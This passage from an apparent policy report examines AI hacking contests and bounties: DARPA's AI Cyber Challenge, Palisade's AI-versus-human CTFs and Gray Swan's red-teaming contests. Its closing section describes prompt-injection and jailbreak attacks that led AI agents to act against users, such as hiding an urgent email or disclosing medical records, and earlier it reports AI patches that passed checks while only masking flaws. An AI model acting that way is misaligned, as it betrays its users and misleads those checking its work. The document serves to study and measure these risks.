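But the prize deserves only part of the credit. Brumley's group at Carnegie Mellon was working on the problem well before 2013, and ForAllSecure was one of the seven teams that DARPA funded from the start. The winning entry was also far from a finished product. Brumley told Eversden that for a DARPA contest "it really only has to work for the developers", and ForAllSecure went through ten versions of Mayhem during the years of military prototyping.

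The Pentagon's first contract specified only defensive uses, although Mayhem could also have been used for offensive hacking. CyberScoop reported that a handful of foreign military organisations approached ForAllSecure after the contest hoping to buy Mayhem or form a partnership, but Brumley turned them down.

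## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to the Cyber Grand Challenge. Entrants again had to build cyber reasoning systems, but the targets were now real open-source programs, and the systems could use large language models, which did not exist in any useful form in 2016. DARPA ran the contest with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed computing credits and technical advice.

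Forty-two teams competed in the August 2024 semifinal, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which later took second place in the competition. The top seven teams each received $2 million to improve their systems over the following year. The final offered another $8.5 million, and DARPA reported total prize money of more than $29 million.

### Six days without human help

The scored final opened on 26 June 2025, after three unscored rehearsals, and lasted about 143 hours. DARPA cut the teams off from their systems at the start. The organisers then sent out 48 challenges in seven phases, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the contest. Each challenge was a version of one of 24 real projects, such as curl, which transfers data over networks, and Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The organisers planted flaws in most of these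 versions, but not all. No team knew beforehand which projects would appear.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes two kinds of challenge. In a full scan, a system had 12 hours to search an entire program for flaws. In a delta scan, it had six hours to find flaws that a particular code change had introduced or exposed. Only flaws in C and Java code counted.

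Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models. If a system exhausted either budget, nothing it submitted afterwards counted towards its score. The systems could reach the approved models and the files they needed to build the software, but not the rest of the internet. Teams could also bring models they had trained themselves, but only Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, did so in the final. It used a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further to analyse C code.

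A proof of vulnerability was an input that reliably crashed the software when the organisers fed it in through one of their test programs. This proved less than DARPA required in 2016, when a machine had to either control exactly how a program crashed or read a secret from its memory. Many crashes only let an attacker knock a service offline. The final therefore tested how well the systems could find flaws, but not how often they could turn those flaws into break-ins.

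### How the points worked

A system could earn points for proofs, for patches (changes to the source code that remove a flaw), for checking bug reports and for bundles. During the round, the organisers broadcast reports of possible flaws, some of them false, and each system had to identify the correct ones. In a bundle, a system linked a proof and a patch that concerned the same flaw, which would save a human developer from matching them.

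| Submission | Points if immediate | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle of a proof and its patch | 4 | 2 |

The value of a proof, patch or verdict fell steadily with time. The organisers multiplied its full value by

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time).

A bundle was worth half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to 3 points if the system also matched them to the right bug report. A system lost as many points for an incorrect bundle as it would have gained for a correct one.

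To score, a patch had to leave the program working and stop every known proof of the flaw, including those submitted by rival teams. Each team's proofs therefore made the test stricter for other teams' patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that a team could also use its proofs to defeat a rival's patches, lowering that rival's accuracy.

Accuracy mattered because the organisers did not want systems to flood developers with guesses. For each challenge, they calculated

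score = (1 − (1 − *r*)⁴) × (proofs + patches + verdicts + bundles),

where *r* was the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. The penalty was mild for moderate error rates. A system that was right 90% of the time lost about a hundredth of one percent of its points, and one that was right half the time lost about 6%. Duplicate proofs carried no accuracy penalty, but surplus patches counted as inaccurate.

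*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Carney, the contest's programme manager, gives enough detail to work out one score by hand. Lacrosse, which finished last, scored on a single flaw. Its patch earned 5.43 points, or 6 × 0.905, so the system must have submitted it about a fifth of the way through the time allowed. Its proof earned 1.68 points, and the bundle, which seems to have cited an earlier and more valuable proof of the same flaw, earned 3.62, for a total of 10.73. Three in every seven of Lacrosse's submissions were accurate, which gives a multiplier of 1 − (4/7)⁴ = 0.893 and a final score of 9.59, which matches the official scoreboard.

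The scoring weights suited DARPA's goal of helping the people who maintain open-source software. A system that found, proved and repaired a flaw immediately could earn 12 points even without a matching bug report, while one that only found and proved it could earn 2. A government worried about attackers might find the second system just as alarming as the first.

### The scoreboard

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, finished first by a wide margin and won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place, and Theori, a company of AI and security researchers in the United States and South Korea, won $1.5 million for third.

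| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Accurate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% |

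The points for proofs and patches are from before the accuracy penalty. Across all seven teams, proofs brought in only 29% of the points.

The column for proofs is the best guide to how well each system could find flaws, and its order differs sharply from the final ranking. 42-b3yond-6ug finished sixth but came second on proofs. Zhang and colleagues attribute its low patch score to a bug in the part of the system that submitted patches. A government using the final ranking to judge which groups could build the most capable attacking tools would have overlooked this team.

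The seven teams together also found more than the winner, Team Atlanta, did alone. They found 54 planted flaws, while Team Atlanta had 43 accepted proofs, some of them for flaws that nobody had planted. Other teams must therefore have found at least 11 planted flaws that Team Atlanta did not.

### Counting the flaws

The systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43, but published accounts give different success rates because they use different totals for the number of flaws planted. At the award ceremony, Carney used a total of 70, which gave rates of 77% and 61%. The contest administrator later reviewed the list and reduced the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%.

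DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the revised figures but wrongly describes the 68% as the share of identified flaws that the teams patched. The teams patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of those they identified.

In the semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%). The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final. By the final, the teams had better language models and another year of work, but the flaws, software and rules had also changed, so the figures are not a reliable measure of the rate of progress.

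The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported 18 of these, with 11 patches. Its officials have called them zero-days, meaning flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which managed disclosure to the projects, puts the number of flaws at 27 in *Hack to the Future*.

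None of these accounts explains the differences. DARPA published its figure on 8 August 2025, while disclosure was still under way, and later checks may have confirmed more. Any such total also depends on how investigators decide whether two crashes have the same cause.

The highest figure, 27, overstates the number of dangerous discoveries. Ada Logics, a security firm, reproduced all 27 flaws, but some fell outside what the projects regard as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for handling office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they do not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Routine code changes had removed other flaws before anyone reported them, and OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service, had already found one. Most of the Java flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list exhaust a program's memory or a similar resource,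 which stops the program but does not give an attacker control of it.

### What the final cost

Running the seven systems in the final cost about $359,000 for computing and language models, including $82,000 for the models. DARPA's most quoted figure is a cost of $152 per successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict or a bundle.

Dividing the total by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions that counted towards accuracy, including the wrong ones. DARPA's figure therefore probably includes duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. The average cost across the 590 submissions would have been about $600.

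Trail of Bits' results give a more useful estimate of roughly $1,400 per flaw found, including repairs. The company spent about $39,600 in the final, found 28 flaws and patched 19. The estimate leaves out the $2 million it received for development, but DARPA required every finalist to publish its system, so others could use the finished system and avoid most of that cost.

### Systems that stopped working

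Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the final from the design documents, the teams' source code, records of the systems' activity, and discussions with the organisers and all seven teams. The study's co-authors include members of Team Atlanta and other finalist teams, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped DARPA run the contest. These ties gave them unusual access but also an interest in how the contest looked.

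They concluded that stability and accuracy decided the ranking. Trail of Bits' system stopped scoring after the third of the seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, and the records show no later activity from either. Both systems still finished second and third. Team Atlanta was ahead by late in the second phase but built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. Lacrosse's system ran out of computing resources and crashed.

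The activity records support that explanation, though it reflects well on the winners, whose system kept running. Team Atlanta also said the hardest part was balancing new ideas with stability under time pressure. Its own system failed on every challenge built from Apache POI.

Theori had about 227 points before penalties and Trail of Bits about 220. But fewer than half of Theori's submissions were accurate, and the 16.3-point penalty moved it from second place to third, behind Trail of Bits, which halved its prize.

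The Java challenges allow a fairer comparison of ability because the organisers released almost all the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. Theori scored highest for proving these flaws, with 31.6 points, followed by All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain with 29.7 and Team Atlanta with 27.0. Team Atlanta remained clearly ahead on Java patches.

As in 2016, the rules banned human help, so a fault that a person might have fixed in minutes could lose a team several days of results. Endurance matters if the danger under study is an AI system that operates for days with nobody in charge, but much less if it is a criminal group using the same system, because someone in the group would notice a crash and restart it.

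### What ordinary fuzzing could find

A high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws an ordinary tool would have found. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues therefore tried plain fuzzing, which means running a program on masses of varied inputs, a method the 2016 machines also relied on. They ran the fuzzer for up to six hours, with 16 processor cores for each relevant test program. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

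The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The organisers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, because those flaws were meant to test repair and the sorting of duplicates.

The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of these were in delta scans, where the system could see which code had changed and work out an input that would reach it. Some flaws could be reached only through a compressed file or a text pattern that random changes almost never match. Others required a well-formed document, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form. A language model can read the code that handles such a file and write an input that satisfies it.

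Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of this improvement. Their clearest evidence is All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain, which added only language models to ordinary fuzzing and found several flaws that the fuzzer missed. The other systems used more techniques, so their results are weaker evidence of what the models contributed.

Together with DARPA's total of 54, these figures imply that the fuzzer found two flaws that all seven finalists missed, and that neither the fuzzer nor the finalists found another seven. The finalists missed some flaws for mundane reasons. Wireshark came with 47 test programs of about 455 megabytes each, enough to fill a system's disks or memory. One flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second attempt, so systems that tried each input once discarded valid proofs. The flaws that nobody found included two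 in curl that required a system to work through encryption or similar calculations, where the language models tended to make mistakes.

The researchers estimated that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three, though nobody entered one. They gave the basic methods easier conditions than the finalists faced. They ran the fuzzer only on test programs that led to a flaw, and it did not have to share its computers among dozens of simultaneous challenges. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to treat a top-three finish as evidence of advanced ability. The 22 flaws that the fuzzer could not find are much better evidence of what AI added.

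### Patches that passed the tests and were wrong

The researchers ran a similar experiment on repairs with two AI agents. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming tool, and the other was a simple agent specialised in patching. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers gave each agent a working proof and the resulting crash report, so neither had to find the flaw.

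Claude Code repaired 33 of the 63 flaws and the specialised agent repaired 31. Together they repaired 36 different flaws, for less than $350 in model fees. Two people independently reviewed the patches that had passed every automatic check, and rejected as wrong 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of the specialised agent's 57 (46%).

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the underlying mistake. For example, an agent might stop an infinite loop by setting an arbitrary limit on repetitions. Other patches fixed only one of the routes to a flaw or changed what the program did. One patch for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels along the edges the wrong colour, which the project's own tests did not detect.

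DARPA's count of 43 repaired flaws may therefore include some bad repairs. The contest was stricter than a simple automatic check because each patch had to withstand proofs from every team and the rules provided for further review after the round. But more proofs would not have exposed the wrong colours.

Proofs of vulnerability are more trustworthy than patches because anyone can run the input and see the crash. This helps with danger testing, which is usually concerned with the attack, but only when success is as obvious as a crash. If a sponsor wants to know whether an AI system's plan for a complicated attack would work, automatic scoring could be wrong as often as it was with the agents' patches, which took Zhang and colleagues two person-weeks to check by hand.

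### Missing logs and a missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues could not determine why systems had succeeded or failed on many of the flaws. The teams had to send the organisers records of their systems' activity, but they left out some logs to keep the systems fast, and the logs they sent often arrived out of order. DARPA had designed the records mainly for scoring and live monitoring. A system that missed a flaw might have been unable to find it, or might have crashed or run out of time before looking for it.

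A system could score zero because it searched properly and found nothing, or because it crashed first. A sponsor looking for dangerous capabilities would need to respond differently to each, since only the first provides any reassurance. Complete logs would have let the organisers tell the two apart.

The organisers also did not enter a baseline system of their own, which would have let them see during the final how much of each score came from standard methods and how much from new ones. Zhang and colleagues later ran experiments that partly fill this gap, but under easier conditions than the finalists faced. They recommend that future organisers run baseline systems alongside the teams and design the logs from the start for later analysis.

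Even with perfect records, no one could have ranked the AI models, because every system combined language models with fuzzers and other tools, and most used models from several companies. Carney's lists of each team's most-used models include OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The results of the final are also a lower bound on what the systems could find, because they left most of their budgets unspent. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. Team Atlanta used the largest share, at 59% of its model credits and 87% of its cloud computing budget. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiments, models' hacking scores were still rising at the largest budgets tried, so the finalists might have found more if they had kept their systems running and spent the rest of their budgets, though the final alone isn't enough to tell how much more.

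### The follow-up bounty

After the final, DARPA and the health agency offered the seven teams another $1.4 million, up to $200,000 each, to use their systems on software that matters to critical infrastructure. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed their dealings with the software's maintainers.

By the time the bounty ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The projects included Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid $830,000, an average of $10,000 per vulnerability.

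These results are better evidence of practical ability than the results on planted flaws, because the software was in real use and nobody had put the flaws there for the teams to find. They also address the common doubt that winning entries work only on a contest's own problems. However, the teams had to adapt their systems to find real flaws instead of planted ones, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. They could also fix a system when it broke, as an attacker could.

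The bounty was less useful for measuring how good the systems were. In the final, the organisers knew of 63 planted flaws and could calculate the share that the teams found. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in Linux or Android, so the bounty's count of 83 cannot be converted into a share. DARPA left $570,000 of the bounty money unspent, and the reported figures do not show whether the teams ran out of flaws they could find, projects willing to work with them, or time.

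The teams kept working after the payments stopped. Woeste reports that FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43. The team 42-b3yond-6ug, which came second on proofs but sixth overall, has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 in other software.

In 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, was unsurprised. He told Cybersecurity Dive that "this is the world that we've been living in for a while now". Theori sells a flaw-finding service based on its own system, and Nighswander cited no direct comparison between that system and Mythos Preview.

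## A hacking contest with bounties for AI teams

DARPA wanted better tools for defenders and learned about attacking skill only incidentally. In March 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, opened two hacking contests to AI teams to measure how well AI can hack. Both ran on the platform of Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, and the AI teams competed against people. No government paid for the contests, but Palisade urged public agencies to fund others like them. These two contests are the most direct test of the idea that a prize can reveal a dangerous capability.

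### Paying outsiders for elicitation

Palisade noted that some in-house tests of hacking ability had scored models far below what other teams soon got out of them. It proposed elicitation bounties as a remedy, because a reward would encourage anyone with a better prompt or harness to share it. By repeating the contest, the sponsor could keep up with AI capabilities without a large staff of specialists. Human entrants would also provide a comparison that a tester would otherwise have to pay for.

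Rethink Priorities, a think tank, described a related scheme in 2023. A third party, such as a testing organisation or a government, would decide which capabilities count as dangerous and publish precise thresholds. It would then pay any member of the public who showed a model crossing one. The thresholds would lie beyond anything professional testers had already found, so each payment would buy new information. Prizes would range from $1,000 to $1 million, though the think tank expected nobody to win the largest. It estimated that a trial would take about $500,000 and four months of staff time.

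Palisade's contests rewarded the best performers, so they would have produced a score however capable AI was. A threshold bounty pays only if someone reaches the threshold, so it can end in a null result. Its advantage is that it directs effort at the danger itself, whereas a high score on a set of puzzles matters only if the puzzles resemble something harmful.

Rethink Priorities had mixed evidence to work with. Companies that pay outsiders to find ordinary software flaws had drawn roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. In 2022 OpenAI offered $10,000 of credits for reports of problems with ChatGPT and received 1,500 entries, but one researcher thought the company's researchers had learned nothing valuable from them, mainly because the contest was badly designed. Organisers of other AI prizes said that precise criteria attract more skilled people than a panel's judgment does.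 However, precise criteria for danger are hard to write, and Rethink Priorities expected the contest to fail if they were written badly.

The think tank also worried that successful entrants might cause harm. For example, a careless bounty hunter might send a phishing scam to real people, whereas a professional tester would try it out in a closed environment. Rethink Priorities therefore favoured trial programmes over permanent ones, with a yearly review of whether it was still safe to invite the public. It thought a government sponsor would make the results more credible but would probably know less about AI safety than AI companies or independent research groups.

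### The two events

AI vs. Humans began on 14 March 2025 and lasted 48 hours. Its puzzles ranged from "Very Easy to Medium", according to CTFtime, a website that lists and rates hacking contests. They covered cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Entrants could solve all of them on their own computers, which suited AI agents that could not operate other machines.

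Cyber Apocalypse was a much larger contest with harder and more varied puzzles, many of which required entrants to interact with a remote machine. It ran for 128 hours, from the afternoon of 21 March to the evening of 26 March, according to Hack The Box's *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 20 | 62 |
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Teams that solved anything | 158 | 3,994 |
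| Most puzzles solved by an AI agent | 19 | 20 |
| Most solved by an agent Palisade entered | 19 | 5 |
| Best agent's rank | 20 | 859 |
| As a share of registered teams | top 5% | top 11% |
| As a share of teams that solved anything | top 13% | top 22% |

The best agent in both events was CAI, a harness whose developers have published its code. Palisade counted seven agents in AI vs. Humans, with CAI and three others tied at 19 puzzles. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) lists eight AI teams, five with 19 puzzles and a sixth with 18. Neither organiser explains the difference, which does not affect the top score.

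Nineteen human teams, about one in eight of those that took an active part, solved all 20 puzzles, so a team that solved 19 could place no higher than twentieth. Hack The Box found that the agents solved those 19 puzzles about as fast as the top human teams, often within minutes of the first human solution.

### Twentieth out of how many

Palisade reported that CAI finished in the top 5% in AI vs. Humans, which is correct for the 403 teams that registered. But 245 of those teams never solved a puzzle, and many may never have tried. Among the 158 that solved at least one, CAI was in the top 13%. In Cyber Apocalypse, counting only teams that solved at least one puzzle moves the result from the top 11% to the top 22%.

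Ranking teams by percentage of all registered teams makes almost any entrant look good. In AI vs. Humans, a team that solved only one very easy puzzle would have placed 158th or better, within the top 40% of registered teams.

The number of teams that solved at least one challenge is a fairer denominator, and Palisade later adopted it. Its paper *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 came 25th in ASIS CTF, one of that year's hardest contests. The headline figure is that GPT-5 beat 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge, and a footnote gives the figure for all 715 registered teams, which is 97%.

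Even this smaller group is not a fixed standard, because its skill depends on who enters. Throughout 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in contests meant mostly for people. In March Claude came 297th in PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, which put it in the top 5% of the 6,533 teams that solved at least one puzzle. In April it entered PlaidCTF, which attracts experts, and solved none of the puzzles. An official who heard only "top 5%" would not know how skilled Claude's opponents were. The tasks a model completed, and how hard they are for a skilled attacker, are a better guide to danger than its rank.

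### Four agents on the same score

The four agents that tied in AI vs. Humans took very different amounts of work. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours building their system, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. An entrant called Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for existing agents. Palisade itself entered an off-the-shelf tool. The remaining agent was Anthropic's Claude.

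All four agents solved every puzzle but one, so the contest could not measure how much further any of them might have gone. Their equal scores therefore do not show that the 500 hours were wasted. A sponsor trying to learn how much elicitation matters would have needed harder puzzles.

Because the agents had equal scores, their order depended on speed. Claude started 32 minutes late because the Anthropic researcher responsible for launching it was moving into a new apartment, and it finished 30th. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd and beaten every other AI team if it had started on time, although this is hard to reconcile with CAI's 20th place. Either way, the delay lowered Claude's ranking for a reason unrelated to the model's capabilities.

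The puzzle that no agent solved was also the hardest for people. Anthropic reports that only about 14% of the human teams solved it. Hack The Box suggested that the solution might require running a program and inspecting its memory, which it thought current agents could not do. That cannot be the full explanation, since CAI's agents can run programs through a Linux command line. Hack The Box also suggested that the program's code might have been too scrambled for the agents, but it stressed that it had confirmed neither theory.

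Claude failed at PlaidCTF less than three weeks after it had solved 19 of 20 puzzles in AI vs. Humans. A week after PlaidCTF, it solved nothing in the qualifying round for the DEF CON tournament. A government that had run only a contest like AI vs. Humans would have learned that agents could solve nearly every puzzle in it, while a contest like PlaidCTF alone would have produced a null result. Claude's limit lay somewhere between the two, and finding it would have taken a contest with puzzles spread evenly from easy to very hard.

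AI vs. Humans is also weak evidence for the value of opening a contest to outside teams. Palisade's own entry, a tool that anyone could have installed, solved as many puzzles as the best outside entry, and the outsiders improved on it only in speed.

The four teams' entries were also not fully independent, because at least three of the agents relied to some extent on Anthropic's models. *CAI* (2025), the developers' account of their system, names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model they used in live contests. Imperturbable drew partly on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic's own entry was Claude. All seven finalists in 2016 had similarly relied on the same fuzzing tool. CAI's developers had good reason to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19 of 23 practice puzzles when they tested seven models with the same simple harness. The next best model solved 14.

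### Three hours out of 128

The gap between the crowd and the organisers was much wider in Cyber Apocalypse, where CAI solved 20 puzzles and Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade's harness could not work with outside machines, so it could not attempt many of the puzzles. A competent in-house team could have fixed this once somebody noticed it, but a team that overlooks such a limitation may wrongly attribute its low score to the model. An outsider with a different harness can expose the mistake. This result supports Palisade's proposal better than anything in AI vs. Humans, though it rests on one comparison and a fairly basic defect.

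CAI's final rank of 859 is a poor measure of what it could do, because its developers switched it off after three hours. By then it had captured 30 of the 77 flags (some puzzles had more than one) and was in 22nd place. Another 837 teams overtook it during the remaining five days. The published rank compares three hours of work by an AI agent with up to 128 hours of work by people.

CAI might not have stayed near 22nd place if it had kept running. In an invitation-only contest held by Airbnb in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 puzzles in the first hour and rose to fourth. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. GPT-5 was among the top three for a third of ASIS CTF before it fell to 25th. These agents quickly solved the puzzles they could and then made little progress, while human teams kept solving more.

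CAI's developers also stopped it after three hours in AI vs. Humans, when it had only the last flag left to find. A sponsor looking for an upper bound therefore couldn't learn whether CAI would have found that flag with another 45 hours, though stopping may have been sensible for a team with other work to do.

The developers describe CAI as mostly autonomous, with a little human help, so its scores do not show what an AI agent achieved alone.

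### The one-hour estimate

Palisade also used the contests to estimate how hard a task AI agents could manage, with the time people need as the measure of difficulty. It borrowed the method from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. For each puzzle, the researchers recorded how long human teams took and whether AI solved it. They then fitted a curve for the chance of success, which falls as human time rises. A simple version of such a curve is

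chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the time at which the chance is one half, and *k* controls how steeply success falls away. The value of *h* is the agents' "time horizon". If *k* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the agents solve 80% of the puzzles that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours.

Palisade concluded that AI agents could reliably solve tasks that take a median contestant about an hour. But this estimate is a 50% time horizon, meaning that the agents would fail half the time on tasks of that length.

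The estimate also depends heavily on which people the AI is compared with. One of Palisade's charts, which The Decoder reproduced, uses the median time of the top 1% of teams in Cyber Apocalypse and puts the horizon at 1.3 hours. Less skilled teams would presumably take longer to solve the same puzzles, so using their times would give a longer horizon for the same AI performance.

Contest times are a poor measure of how long people worked on a puzzle. Reworr and colleagues measured human times from when the organisers published a puzzle to when a team solved it. On one cryptography puzzle, the median was almost six hours, while the fastest team took 25 minutes and GPT-5 took 35. Many of the slower teams were probably working on other puzzles or asleep for part of that time. *CAI* contains a more extreme case from Hack The Box's practice puzzles. The first person to solve one "very easy" puzzle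 did so after more than four days, while CAI took 19 seconds, but it is unlikely that anyone worked on the puzzle for that long. On Hack The Box's practice machines, where people compete hard to be first, CAI was slower than the fastest person on ten of the 11 it tried. Its developers regard the machines as a more realistic test than the puzzles.

These delays raise the estimated horizon because they make puzzles look harder than they are. CAI's early exit from Cyber Apocalypse lowers the estimate, since any puzzle it never reached counts as a failure if no other agent solved it. The published figures are not enough to determine which error is larger.

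*Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) gives an independent estimate, made in June 2025 by applying METR's method to five existing sets of hacking tasks. The best models had a horizon of six minutes, about a tenth of Palisade's figure. Peters gave each model one attempt per task and lists that as a limitation. Better elicitation by contestants may explain part of the gap, but the two projects also used different tasks and different human completion times, so the gap does not measure how much the contestants contributed.

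Both figures are long out of date. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research put the horizon of two early-2026 models at about three hours of expert work. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that later models exceeded the projected trend.

Comparisons with human players in open contests have also become harder to trust. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of the participants at one 2025 event used AI. A contest organiser who writes as sylvie reported that many players in 2026 believed nobody could place well in a leading qualifier without letting AI solve some of the puzzles. Hack The Box now has a contest for measuring human skill that forbids autonomous solving, and its organisers can ask teams to explain their reasoning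 before awarding a prize. A sponsor that wanted cheap human data like Palisade's today would have to police the human teams as well as the AI teams.

### Who came

Palisade invited nine start-ups to compete, but none accepted. Seven or eight AI teams took part in AI vs. Humans, and four took part in Cyber Apocalypse. Palisade recorded four agents as solving 19 puzzles. One was its own, and another came from Anthropic, which already tests its models in-house. Only the other two, CAI and Imperturbable, came from the independent outsiders a bounty is meant to attract.

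Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb suggests that a $7,500 pool should draw about 150 participants. AI vs. Humans did attract about 150 active human teams, but people who enjoy hacking puzzles can join for fun and start immediately, whereas an AI team has to prepare an agent first. The best AI team received $750. A start-up that sells AI hacking tools may also have thought a small prize wasn't worth the risk of a public defeat, though this is a guess, since the reasons can't be determined from the refusals alone.

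The low turnout would have mattered most if every agent had failed, because the firms most likely to have strong hacking agents had not entered.

In November 2025, Hack The Box held Neurogrid, its first contest for AI agents alone, and offered a larger prize of $50,000 in AI credits to the top three teams. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an entry that captured 38 of 45 flags and finished fifth. The entrant solved nothing by hand but watched the agents and encouraged them to try something else when they gave up. The four teams above could have captured at most seven more flags, so the leading agents were again close to the maximum score. 0ca published the records of every attempt, so others can check where the agent failed and why. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge often could not do this.

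Palisade, meanwhile, had gone back to testing with a single team. To test GPT-5, Reworr and colleagues either used OpenAI's programming tool Codex or pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a short prompt asking for a full solution. If the answer was wrong, they showed the model the error message. With that modest effort, GPT-5 solved ten puzzles across three contests, including the one in which it came 25th. The researchers advised governments to set up teams that test frontier models directly and continuously, and to fund evaluation and elicitation before building their own AI models or hacking tools.

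## Public contests to break AI safeguards, and vetted bounties in biology

In the largest public AI contests, contestants win money if their prompts get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Testers call this probing "red teaming" and a prompt that defeats the safeguards a "jailbreak."

The results are little evidence of a model's underlying ability, mainly because the forbidden actions are usually easy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which contestants tried to make an email assistant mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. Any email program can mark a message as read, so the scenario tested whether the assistant would act against its user, not whether it had the ability to. Some forbidden tasks do take skill, but when a model refuses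 one, the result doesn't show whether the model could have done it.

### The 2025 challenge

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers, runs these contests on a website called the Arena. Its first championship, in 2024, offered $40,000 in bounties, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. The AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, was much bigger. The UK's AI Security Institute was its main sponsor, helped calibrate the automatic judging, and decided every appeal that needed human review. The US AI Safety Institute was co-judge, though Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prize money, which helped pay for attacks on their own models.

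*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, identified only by code names, to behave harmfully. The organisers released 44 simulated jobs in four weekly waves. Each job had a harmful behaviour to bring about, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to carry out every behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) paid $171,800 to 161 contestants, or less than ten cents in prizes per attempt, a rate at which an institute could hardly have hired testers.

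The UK institute also got a recruiting tool. The ten highest-placed contestants won fast-tracked job interviews there and at Gray Swan.

The top five contestants all finished with 924 distinct successes, so speed decided their order. The contest had 22 models and 44 behaviours, which make 968 combinations. A five-way tie so close to that number suggests that the leaders had run out of targets, much as four AI agents had in Palisade's easier contest.

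The attacks remained useful after the contest. The organisers selected 4,700 of them and tried them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single attempt per behaviour worked on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and that most models failed on nearly all the behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. An in-house team could rerun such a collection on each new model, though developers can also train their models against old attacks.

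### The contest of late 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary restructured the US institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) records. The centre also took part in Gray Swan's next large contest, this time contributing to the methods of analysis, and was to receive the contest data for use in its own tests. The British institute again helped sponsor the contest and design the scenarios.

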